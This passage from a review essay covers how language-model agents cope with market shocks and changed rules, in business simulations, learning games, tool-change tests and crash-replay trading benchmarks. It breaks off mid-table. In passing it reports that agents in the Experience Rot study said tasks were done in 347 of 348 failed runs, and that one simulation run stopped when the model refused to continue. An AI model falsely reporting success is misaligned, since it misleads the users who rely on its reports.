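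Some of the surviving companies may also have been close to bankruptcy. Kimi K2.6's best run lost about $956,000 in 500 days. If the companies were still losing money at their average rates, Kimi K2.6 had about three weeks left and Gemini 3.5 Flash had about six. They may have cut spending to almost nothing by then, but some of the survivors could easily have gone bankrupt in a longer simulation. With only three runs, surviving all of them is consistent with a true bankruptcy rate as high as 63%.

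The models that pursued growth did much better on average. GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs average $3.77 million, counting its two bankruptcies as zero. Claude Fable 5 averages at least $4.2 million, even if its unreported third run ended with nothing. That is more than ten times Qwen 3.7 Max's best result. The owner of a single company might still refuse such a high risk of bankruptcy, but Qwen 3.7 Max would be a poor alternative, since even its best run lost 63% of the money.

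A high risk of bankruptcy does not reliably lead to growth either. Grok 4.20 went bankrupt three times, never lasted beyond day 59 and earned nothing for its owners. These early failures probably had more to do with how fast the agent spent its money than with the business cycle or competitors.

### Spending down a reserve on purpose

In *CEO-Bench*, agents needed to spend part of their starting cash to grow. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30 while the agent paid for development, advertising and computing capacity. The company later grew to $12.6 million, with several large falls along the way. An agent that treated the first fall as an emergency and stopped investing would have missed this growth.

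Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, and no model finished it with more cash than it started with. They interpret this as weakness even at short-term planning. That may be right, but 50 days is also very little time for investments to pay off. Even in Claude Fable 5's best run of the longer version, its cash on day 30 was well below the starting amount.

A large reserve did not guarantee survival. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000, so it lost more than 99% of the peak whether or not both figures come from the same run. An agent with a large reserve can still spend it on a strategy that has stopped working.

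Two of the successful agents protected their money by shrinking the company. Claude Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early but had no customers left by the middle of its best run, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420. A company without customers loses nothing when a competitor improves, and the score counts only cash on the last day. This strategy works well when the agent knows that the simulation ends on day 500, but a real owner would want the company to still be worth something afterward.

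Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week. On day 469 it wrote a program that projected its cash under several assumptions, including a "storm" in which only 40% of the customers due to pay that week stayed. The storm would have cost it about $129,000 that week, or 1% of its cash. An agent needs this kind of calculation to size a buffer, although by then the company had so much cash that the result made little difference.

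### Did better forecasters survive longer?

Chen and colleagues compared the cash forecasts that five models made early in their runs. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had much smaller errors and lasted much longer than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which all went bankrupt in every run.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the better forecasters understood delayed consequences better. An agent that accounts for bills arriving this week and customers paying next month is less likely to overspend. But the comparison uses only the first four weeks and five models chosen from the strong and weak ends of the ranking. A stronger model might both forecast and manage better, without one causing the other.

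The forecasts also concern ordinary business. An agent can accurately predict next month's cash without accounting for what a competitor might do on day 300. Asking for a 5th percentile as well as a single figure would show whether the agent had allowed for a bad outcome and kept enough cash to survive one. Forecasts made late in the run, when competitors' jumps are larger, would reveal more about shocks than those from the first month.

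### A fixed policy that earned $15.76 million

A simple program beat all 16 models, finishing with $15.76 million. It sets fixed prices, chooses one group of customers and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. It adjusts computing capacity to recent use and never negotiates, does market research or calls a language model.

The program includes a crude buffer rule that stops optional spending when cash falls to $100,000. Chen and colleagues also tried a floor of $300,000 and got exactly the same result. Cash therefore probably never fell low enough for the rule to matter, and the program succeeded by investing steadily in something profitable. With no revenue, this spending would have used up $1 million in about 140 days, so an unlucky start could have been dangerous.

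The program also had two advantages. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions on seed 42, the seed on which they tested the models, and reported the best one. The program also used the simulator's table of which advertising channel works best for each group, while the agents had to work this out from sales data. Its score therefore shows that a steady policy could have done very well in this particular world, but not that a manager without inside information would have found it.

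Yan and colleagues chose the fixed policy for *CEO Arena* more strictly, in a separate search over 75 simulated worlds, but it lost money on average. *CEO Arena* differs from *CEO-Bench* in many ways, most importantly in that its firms compete with one another. Running the *CEO-Bench* program on 20 new seeds would show how much of its $15.76 million came from tuning.

Testing the models on new seeds would also help, because a model that happened to pick a strategy well suited to seed 42 would look better than it is.

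### Weakening the competitors

Chen and colleagues also tested how much the competitors add to the task's difficulty. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 against competitors that copied less of the agent's progress, at three reduced levels, then against competitors that only followed their preset schedule, and then with no competitors. Weaker competition generally made the task easier, and removing the competitors made it much easier. With normal competitors, the best of the model's three runs had ended with $38,000, and one had gone bankrupt.

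This comparison is the closest that *CEO-Bench* comes to matched runs, and it shows that a changing market causes a good part of the trouble, at least for this one model. It can't show that sudden changes are the problem, because removing competitors removes both the jumps and the long-term rise in what customers expect. A gradual rise of the same total size might bankrupt just as many agents.

The simulator allows a sharper test because it uses separate random sequences for its different parts. Researchers could remove a single competitor jump from a run without changing the rest of the schedule. They could also spread the same rise in expectations over 60 days instead of one. If agents survived the gradual version but failed the sudden one, that would be direct evidence that they have difficulty with shocks.

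### Results that changed between versions

Chen and colleagues first published *CEO-Bench* in June 2026 and have since revised it. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes an earlier set of results, which looked much better for the best models:

| Best run | Earlier results | Revised results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
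| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $33,000 |
| Fixed program | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

Three models beat the fixed program in the earlier results, but none did in the revised ones. GPT-5.5 went from a profit of $20 million to a loss of nearly everything, although it went bankrupt in two of three runs in both sets of results.

The revised paper does not compare the two sets of results. The fixed program's score is identical in both, which suggests that the simulation's basic economy stayed the same, unless Chen and colleagues didn't run the program again. The team may have changed the harness, or parts of the simulation that the program never uses, such as negotiations with large customers. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since the best of three runs is a very unstable measure when most runs fail.

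The harness affects the results. Coding harnesses produced poor results in both versions, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the first and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the second. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software development are the cause. The Decoder also reports problems with Claude Fable 5's earlier runs: one stopped because the model refused to continue, and Claude Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in the other two.

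Descriptions of a model's character are no more stable than its score. The cautious Claude Opus 4.7 had seemed to survive by cutting costs, but it went bankrupt in one of its three revised runs. A company that chose it for safety based on the earlier account would have relied on very little data.

The earlier version also measured how quickly each model detected a competitor's move, a measure the revised paper leaves out. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both faster than the average of the other models, but GPT-5.5 still went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

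## Noticing that the rules have changed: repeated-choice experiments

After a bad month, an agent that runs a company has to judge whether it was unlucky or whether the underlying conditions have changed. Psychologists have long studied this problem with short games in which a player chooses repeatedly among the same options while the experimenter secretly changes the rules. Researchers now give these games to language models. The stakes are tiny compared with a bankruptcy, but the games are simple enough that researchers can calculate what a sensible player should do.

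### Bad luck or a regime change?

Suppose that an advertising campaign loses money in 20% of weeks. After a certain change in the market, it would lose money in 80% of weeks. Before seeing any new results, the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that this change has just happened. After n losing weeks in a row:

Odds of a change = (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2)ⁿ

Each loss multiplies the odds by four, because a loss is four times as likely after the change as before it. A profitable week divides them by four. After three losses the odds are 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%, and after four they are 256 to 99, or about 72%. The starting probability matters a lot:

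| Losses in a row | Change starts at 10% | Change starts at 1% | Change starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% | 2% |
| 3 | 88% | 39% | 6% |
| 4 | 97% | 72% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 91% | 51% |

An agent that always gave up after three losses would often be wrong. Even if the market never changes, a 100-week campaign has about a 47% chance of losing money three weeks in a row at some point.

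When to act also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If keeping a failed campaign is as bad as dropping a good one, the agent should drop the campaign once a change is more likely than not, which takes four losses. If keeping a failed campaign is ten times as bad, the agent should drop it once the probability of a change exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. That takes only two losses, so the agent should act then even though a change probably hasn't happened.

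An agent fails to *detect* a change if its estimated probability of a change stays low despite strong evidence. If that estimate rises but the agent's choices stay the same, it has failed to *act*. Experimenters can distinguish these failures by looking at what the agent wrote, what it checked, or how it behaves when they tell it about the change.

### Surprises when nothing has changed

In *decisions from experience*, players learn what each option pays only by seeing the results. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) used four such games, each with 100 rounds and fixed odds. After every round, players saw what both options had paid. In one game, option A always paid nothing, while option B paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. Another game reversed the signs,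 so B usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10.

The players were 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both people and models behaved as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did. In the game with the rare loss, people chose B in 71% of rounds and the models chose it in 74% to 90%, depending on the model and prompt format.

They responded differently to the rare outcome. People often switched after a surprise, even one that favored the choice they had just made. In the first game, people who had picked A, and so had just avoided a 10-point loss, switched to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% after an ordinary round. In the second, people who had just won 10 points with B switched to A 67% of the time, compared with 48% after losing a point with B. Psychologists call this pattern "surprise triggers change".

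Horowitz and Plonsky report that the models showed no such pattern, although they give switching rates only for people. Depending on the model and format, 78 to 91% of the models' choices matched a rule that picks whichever option had the better outcome in the last round, compared with 67% of people's choices. After a 10-point loss, the models mostly avoided B for one round and then went back to it. They did this even when every prompt listed the full history, from which they could have calculated the averages.

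The human habit doesn't help in these games, because the result of one round can't be used to predict the next. It could help if the rules sometimes changed, since even a lucky surprise may mean the player has misunderstood the situation. Following the latest result would be a poor policy in a crash, because the agent would leave the market after the first bad day and return after the first good one.

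### When the better option becomes the worse one

In *reversal learning*, one option gives better rewards for a while, then becomes the worse one without the player being told. *Perseveration* is sticking with a choice after evidence shows it has stopped working. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) measured perseveration in DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Each model played 200 games of 250 rounds under each of two schedules.

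The player chose between two planets, and each visit won or lost 100 coins. The chances of winning on the two planets were 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%, depending on the phase. A phase ended once the player had made the right choice in at least seven of the last ten rounds, or otherwise after 16 rounds. The three phases followed either a fixed cycle or a random order. The instructions warned the models that the better planet might change several times.

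| Player | Switched after a loss (fixed / random) | Rounds of perseveration (fixed / random) | Wins (fixed / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% / 3.8% | 19.6 / 27.4 | 84 / 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% / 21.0% | 7.2 / 10.1 | 126 / 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.1% / 20.9% | 7.3 / 10.9 | 120 / 131 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 137 |

A player who flipped a coin every round would win 125 times on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 won fewer under both schedules, and GPT-5.2 won fewer under the fixed one. A player can do worse than chance because a phase ends early if the player does well but otherwise lasts the full 16 rounds.

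People switched after about half of their losses. That would be too often if the odds never changed, but in this game they changed every 7 to 16 rounds, so the chance of a change in any one round was around 10%. At that rate, two losses in a row make a change more likely than not. After a full reversal, it takes an average of 2.8 rounds to lose twice in a row, which is close to the 2.9 rounds that people persevered. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 persevered several times as long, which was too slow for this game.

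The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 probably exaggerate its perseveration. No phase lasts more than 16 rounds, so averages of 20 and 27 must include rounds from later phases, when the old choice may have become the better one again. Sticking with a choice makes more sense under the random order, where an even phase leads back to the earlier odds half of the time, than in the fixed cycle, where it never does. All three models also won more often under the random order. The comparison between schedules is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models commit more strongly when changes are unpredictable.

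To find out why the models were slow, the researchers fitted a simple learning rule to the choices:

New value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

They fitted a learning rule with one learning rate for gains and another for losses. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate for losses was about 0.03, compared with 0.76 for people, so a loss barely changed its estimate of an option's value. Gemini 3 Flash's rate for losses was about 0.26, similar to its rate for gains, but it almost always picked the option with the higher estimated value, even when the gap was small. DeepSeek's problem looks more like a failure to detect the change, while Gemini updated its estimates but rarely switched until the other option's estimate was higher. This account only describes the choices, and the fitted rates depend on the version of the rule. Gemini's rate for losses drops to about 0.15 in a version that also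 updates the option the player didn't choose.

Models can stick with one option even when the rules never change. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), the same three researchers gave older models two options that each paid off 25% of the time throughout. People split their choices about evenly. At the lowest randomness setting, the models chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90 to 97% of runs. A reversal experiment therefore needs matched runs without a reversal to separate slow detection of a change from a general tendency to repeat the same answer.

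### Sorting cards

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test dates from the 1940s. A player matches each card to one of four others by color, shape or number of symbols, and learns only whether the match was right. After a set number of correct matches in a row, the experimenter changes the rule without saying so. A player who then uses the old rule makes a *perseverative error*.

Unlike the planet game, this test gives reliable feedback. A player who knows the rule never gets a card wrong by chance, so a single error after a string of correct matches proves that the rule has changed.

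*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. The rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all did better than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the people.

The four models that beat the people typically made more perseverative errors than other errors, while the people did the reverse. Even a perfect player makes one perseverative error at each rule change, because that error is the only sign of the change, so the perseverative share has to rise as a player's other mistakes disappear. A high share therefore doesn't by itself show rigidity. The instructions also gave away much of the solution by stating that the rule changes periodically and that an error message means it is time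 to adjust.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports the opposite result. Over 102 rounds with each of 30 prompts, every model was much less accurate than people. People also made fewer perseverative errors as they saw more of the new rule, while the models' error rate stayed the same. Differences in models and instructions may explain the disagreement, which is a reason not to rely on any single version of the test.

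More recent models do well, at least in text. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, alongside 11 people. The rule changed after five correct matches in a row, and the score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses. One error followed by five correct matches gives a score of 0.83, and two errors give 0.71. People averaged 0.84 when they could see the full history, as the models could. When the researchers described the cards in words, the best models matched or exceeded the human range.

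When the cards were shown as pictures, weaker models made most of their errors after finding the right rule. They drifted away from it or returned to one that the feedback had already shown to be wrong. These are failures to keep a rule rather than to notice a new one, though some may come from misreading the pictures. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had reached a more favorable conclusion about models that process images.

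Recent models seem to handle card sorting better than the planet game. This could be because card sorting gives reliable feedback, so the models don't have to judge whether a bad result is due to chance. It could also be because Haznitrama and colleagues let the models reason at length before each choice, while Wang and colleagues required a single letter with no explanation. Letting the models reason in the planet game would show which difference matters.

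### Frequent changes and rare ones

In all these games with changing rules, a change comes every few rounds, so a good player soon learns to expect one and should switch after one or two bad results. If a change has only a 0.1% chance of happening, it takes five losses in a row to make it more likely than not that one has happened. An agent that reacted to a slow month in a real company as quickly as a good player does in these games would keep abandoning sound strategies. Some of the persistence that counts as an error in the planet game would be reasonable where changes are rare.

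A severe shock may also be easier to recognize than a reversal. If a particular fall in sales is 1,000 times as likely in a crash as in a normal month, seeing it once raises the probability of a crash from 0.1% to about 50%. When delay could lead to ruin, the agent should act well before the probability reaches 50%. The games test whether an agent revises a choice as moderate evidence builds up, which matters more for slow declines like those in EnterpriseArena than for sudden collapses.

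A test closer to a rare shock would have a long stable period, no warning and a single change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) used a single reversal to test Centaur, a model built to imitate human choices. Centaur's training data included a similar task with several reversals. Over 32 seeds, its average shift away from the option that had stopped giving rewards was weak, and on some seeds it didn't shift at all.

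### Agents that stop checking

A change is harder to notice when nothing appears to go wrong. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Experience Rot* with six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. In one test, an agent scheduled an event using a calendar tool that listed participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests", and the agent received the updated tool definition with its next request. If the agent still used the old name, the service accepted the call and stored an event with no participants.

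With complete documentation available, agents that had never used the tool succeeded in 88 to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change. Agents that had used the old version succeeded in 26 to 49%, while agents that had used the current version always succeeded. These two experienced groups differed only in which version they had used, so the experiment isolates the effect of the change. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent told the user that the task was done.

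In most of these cases, the agent failed to detect the change. Experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. When an agent made the old request and then looked at the stored record, it fixed the mistake 94 of 97 times.

Other agents had the evidence and didn't use it. One noted that the tool's definition no longer listed a field, then used the field anyway because it had worked before. This resembles the forecasting models that mentioned a possible break and then dropped the idea. When the service returned the stored record after every request, the success rate rose from 45% to 79%. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the record showed the mistake and the agent didn't correct it.

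Telling agents that the service had changed raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to check the stored result raised it to 91% but more than doubled the number of model calls. The equivalent check for a company would be looking at its bank balance every month, which GPT-5.4 stopped doing before its lender went bankrupt.

More experience before a change made agents less likely to succeed after it. After one earlier task, 46% succeeded, compared with 33% after three and 26% after ten. Of the results from these small tasks, this is the most relevant to rare shocks, because a rare shock usually follows a long period in which the old approach worked. However, ten short tasks are a much shorter history than ten years of steady growth, and a calendar entry without guests has minor consequences.

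### Tools that stop working during a task

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, July 2026) turns card sorting into a longer task for agents with a full harness. The agent arranges meetings for 90 turns. It has three groups of tools, all designed to find a free time, that differ only in their names and descriptions. Only one group works at a time, and tools from the other two return a failure message. The working group can change without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65.

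Ye started 16 runs for each model, saved each run at turns 40 and 65, and continued it from both points in several ways, including one with no change. The table gives the share of meetings that the agent completed in the 25 turns after each point, either with no change or when a group that had never worked before became the only one that did. The capability index combines results from public benchmarks.

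| Model | Capability index | Turn 40, no change | Turn 40, new group | Turn 65, no change | Turn 65, new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 98% | 87% | 100% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 94% | 66% | 75% | 44% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 37 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 36 | 80% | 39% | 81% | 23% |

When the change came at turn 40, the four models lost 11, 28, 40 and 41 percentage points, with the more capable models losing less. This link between capability and resilience mostly disappears when the change came at turn 65, where GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 each lost 31 or 32 points. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of meetings after a switch to a new group, which supports the link, but it had only six runs. The evidence is suggestive at best because so few models were tested.

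GPT-5.5 did well at turn 40 by hedging rather than by moving quickly to the new group. It sent only a quarter of its calls there, and on about half of the turns it called all three groups. Hedging works much like a buffer, except that an extra call has almost no downside.

The weaker results have different causes. By turn 40, DeepSeek V4 Pro had settled on the working group in 12 of 16 runs. When those runs later went wrong, the agent went back to that group every time, a pattern known as perseveration. MiMo V2.5 had settled on the working group in only two runs, so its main problem was finding a group that worked at all.

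Missing information doesn't explain the perseveration. When Ye replaced the bare failure message with one stating that the tool was temporarily unavailable, neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro adapted better, although this check used only four or five runs per model. In one DeepSeek run, the agent wrote "All failed" and then drafted the invitation with times from another tool, but it kept calling the same broken tools for the rest of that 25-turn stretch.

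Ye then added an instruction to keep using whatever had just worked and to switch groups as soon as a tool failed. Ye scored each agent by multiplying the shares of its calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that sends half of its calls there after each of two changes scores 0.25, even if it completes every meeting. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo V2.5's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 0.25 to 0.32.

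The two more capable models could therefore detect the change and act on it, but didn't do so reliably without the instruction. The other two barely improved even with it. The instruction suits this test because a failed call always means the tool's group has stopped working. But in the advertising example, a good campaign loses money in one week out of five, so an agent that followed the same instruction would drop it after its first bad week.

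## Trading through a market crash

A trading agent will miss many recoveries if it sells after every bad week, but it will take the full loss if it never sells and the market keeps falling. Researchers have tested language models on this choice using real market history. In some tests the agents look reckless in falling markets, while in others they lose less than a passive investor. These results appear to conflict, but comparing them requires knowing how much of its money each agent held in stocks.

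### How a trading agent decides

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) introduced rta-bench-1, a test that replays three periods of the American stock market: 2020, which included the Covid crash and rebound; the long decline of 2022; and a rally from January to November 2026. Six small and mid-sized models from four companies, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in 91 runs. Wang did not test the strongest models available.

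After every fifth trading day, the harness sends the model the state of the market, the model's holdings, and recent prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large companies. The model replies with a list of orders, which the harness fills at the next morning's opening prices, deducting trading costs. The model starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten stocks. Uninvested cash earns interest.

The harness also labels the market "risk-on", "neutral", "uncertain" or "risk-off", so the agent doesn't have to detect a crash entirely on its own. Because the agent can't borrow, it can lose a lot of money in a crash but is very unlikely to be ruined. The test therefore mainly measures how an agent responds once a fall is under way.

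An agent's return depends on how much stock it holds, when it holds it and which stocks it picks. Suppose that the market falls 20% in a year while cash earns 2%. An agent with half its money in an index fund and half in cash loses about 9%. It beats the market by 11 percentage points without any skill at picking stocks or timing its trades. Economists separate the two with a regression:

Return above cash = α + β × (market return above cash) + random variation

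*Beta* (β) measures how strongly the agent's portfolio moves with the market, and is about 0.5 in this example. *Alpha* (α) is the return that this exposure doesn't explain. Wang's version of alpha also accounts for how much the agent favored small companies, growth companies and stocks that had recently done well.

No run had a statistically significant alpha, but a single run is a weak test because an agent would need an alpha of about 14% a year to stand out from chance. The average over all runs is more informative, and it was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%). When Wang replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector, the agents' real trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. How well an agent did in a crash therefore depended mostly on how much stock it held and when.

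### Selling in 2020

In 2020, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index lost 33.7% in 23 trading days, which gave each agent four or five chances to act. At the market's peak on February 19, the agents had an average of 69% of their money in stocks. At the low on March 23, they had 14%. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%. Wang concludes that they sold near the bottom and bought back late.

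The evidence for buying back late is stronger than the evidence for selling near the bottom. Wang reports losses during the fall for six runs, by GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These agents started with 90% in stocks and lost 16.6% by the low. If they had kept 90% in the index, they would have lost about 30%, so they must have sold much of their stock well before the low, unless they owned companies that fell far less than the market. Headlines apparently didn't help them get out, since agents without headlines lost about as much.

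Selling also cost less than it might seem. After falling 33.7%, the index had to rise 51% to regain its peak, which it did by August. An agent that lost 16.6% in the fall and then put 30% of its money in stocks at the low would have gained about 15% in the rebound, leaving it 4% below its old peak when the index had fully recovered. An investor who might have needed the money in March could reasonably accept that shortfall in exchange for a drawdown half as deep.

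Hindsight also makes it easier to judge whether the agents bought back too slowly. In 2008 the American market fell by about 50%, and an agent that bought back once prices were down by a third would have lost a quarter of the money it invested. Waiting would have avoided that loss, even though it reduced the agents' returns in 2020. To measure the average cost of waiting, a tester could replay the 2020 fall up to March 23 and then continue it in several ways, some with a rebound and some with further losses.

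Across all three periods, the stocks that agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days, which suggests that the agents tended to sell slightly too early. But the 56 companies are among today's largest, so most of them did well over these years. After 20 days, the stocks that agents had sold were ahead of the index by 0.94%, and those they had bought were ahead by 1.01%.

The simulation charges each agent for its own effect on prices, but the agents don't affect one another. If many of them sold at the same time, they could push prices down further, as happens in the simulated market of *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026).

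### Losing less in 2022 by owning less

The table shows average returns in the runs where Wang hid the companies' names:

| | 2020 return | 2022 return | 2022 beta | 2026 return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +0.9% | −3.7% | 0.29 | +7.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +13.7% | −8.4% | 0.46 | +6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +16.9% | −5.3% | 0.58 | +7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +25.4% | +0.4% | 0.55 | +8.1% |
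| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +7.4% | +1.4% | 0.01 | +2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.6% | −1.6% | 0.25 | −0.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | 1 | +12.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | | +19.0% |

In 2022 all six models did much better than the index, mainly because they held an average of only 44% of their money in stocks. Claude Haiku 5.5, the extreme case, made four trades all year, and its 1.4% gain was essentially interest on cash. Holding a lot of cash reduced the models' returns in the 2026 rally, when all six trailed the index.

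Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the index in 2020 and avoided a loss in 2022, but it had only one run in each period, and two runs of the same model that differed only in their seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Its alpha in 2022 was slightly negative, so according to Wang's regression, its result that year came from the kinds of stocks it favored and not from picking good companies.

The trend-following rule buys and sells according to moving averages of past prices. It beat every model's average in 2020 and 2026, though not in 2022. Wang tested five such rules, and the other four earned between 2% and 28% in 2020, so the best rule's result was probably partly luck. Still, it shows that an agent could do well in 2020 without a forecast.

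### The effect of a cash rule

An owner could reduce exposure by telling the agent to hold more cash. Wang tried this with GPT-5.6 Luna on a shorter list of nine large stocks and index funds, using two seeds in each period. One instruction was to hold at least 30% cash whenever the market was uncertain or risk-off. It lowered the average share of the portfolio in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and the maximum drawdown by 9.4 points.

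Luna must often have held more cash than the instruction required, because the share of its portfolio in stocks fell by an average of 30.3 points. Meeting a 30% cash requirement exactly would lower that share by at most 30 points, even if the agent had been fully invested before and the rule applied every day. In a calm market, the rule should have no effect.

Wang gives separate results for 2020 and 2022 for three related instructions. Two of them demand a fixed share of cash at all times. The third combines the conditional cash rule with three others: put at most 25% of the money in one stock, sell any stock once it has lost 8% since the purchase, and favor stocks whose price is higher than their average over the last 200 days. The table shows the change from Luna's ordinary instructions, in percentage points:

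| Instruction | Share in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Return in 2022 | Return in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold 30% cash | −36.7 | −12.7 | +11.9 | −21.4 |
| Always hold 50% cash | −49.6 | −18.4 | +24.3 | −24.8 |
| All four risk rules | −28.1 | −8.0 | +12.6 | −25.5 |

Holding more cash helped in 2022, when prices fell and stayed down, and hurt in 2020, when they fell and recovered. An investor who cared only about returns would want the 30% cash floor only if years like 2022 were nearly twice as common as years like 2020. But the floor reduced the drawdown in all six pairs of runs, so it might still appeal to someone who cares about surviving the worst month.

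The four risk rules' effect on returns is much less certain than their effect on exposure. The rules raised returns by 7.3 points on average in an earlier pilot with three models and one seed per period, but lowered returns by 7.5 points in the later study. Both intervals include zero, so a builder can't rely on either figure.

The agents were also reluctant to take large risks. In a separate experiment, Wang let three models borrow to hold positions worth up to twice their money, but none of them did. By contrast, GPT-4o pursued aggressive growth in the Cambridge car game, which led to its dismissal, though Wang's models had no chief executive's job to keep and no board demanding growth. When Wang let the models bet on falling prices, they gained 9.0 points in 2022 but lost 14.4 in 2020, because they placed those bets after the crash.

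### Did the models remember the crash?

All six models finished training after 2022, so contamination could have helped them in both falling markets. Wang therefore ran each period in two versions. A *named* run shows real companies and dates. A *blind* run replaces companies with codes such as "S01" and dates with day numbers, and rescales every stock price to start at 100. It also hides well-known people and products in the headlines.

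Wang then tested memory directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any market data, how particular stocks moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. For moves after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recalled 2022 fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52, while Llama 3.2 3B recalled almost nothing.

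Luna apparently didn't use this knowledge. When Wang gave it the same market data with and without names and asked for a 20-day forecast, the names did not improve its accuracy. Its trading results point the same way. These are averages of its six blind and six named runs in each period:

| Period | Blind return | Named return | Blind beta | Named beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +0.9% | +14.4% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
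| 2022 | −3.7% | −9.7% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 2026 | +7.8% | +9.1% | 0.35 | 0.73 |

Luna seems to have been more willing to own companies it could recognize, whatever the market was doing. When it could see company names, its beta rose by about as much in 2026 as in 2020, although most of the 2026 period came after its training data ended. The 2020 results alone would suggest that Luna recognized the crash and held on for the rebound, but if it had been trading on memory, it should also have done better in 2022, when seeing the names made it lose more. In 2020, it also traded less than half as often when it could see the names.

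This makes contamination a smaller problem here than it could have been, but a tester who ran only the named version of 2020 would conclude that Luna handles crashes quite well. Agents in the blind version may still have recognized the 2020 crash from its prices, but they held almost no stock at the low, so if they did recognize it, they made little use of it.

Live trading avoids the problem. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models trade on current prices for 50 days, but nobody can rerun those days with a newer model or more seeds.

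### Reckless or safer than the index?

Two other tests produced seemingly opposite results. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built FINSABER, a test covering 2004 to 2024. They ran two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and concluded that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. In *StockBench*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 large American stocks from March to June 2025. Every model had a smaller maximum drawdown than a passive investor who bought all 20 stocks at the start and held them.

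Much of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Li and colleagues' conclusion about falling markets rests mainly on the *Sharpe ratio*:

Sharpe ratio = average return above cash ÷ volatility of returns

In falling markets, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of −0.28, compared with −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. A low Sharpe ratio can show that an agent traded badly, but not that it held too much stock, because the ratio hardly changes when an investor holds more cash. Suppose a stock portfolio returns 20 points less than cash with a volatility of 25%, for a ratio of −0.8. With half the money in cash, the shortfall is 10 points and the volatility is 12.5%, so the ratio is still −0.8, although the investor has lost far less.

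Measured by drawdown, the two tests largely agree:

| Test | Agents' maximum drawdown | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|
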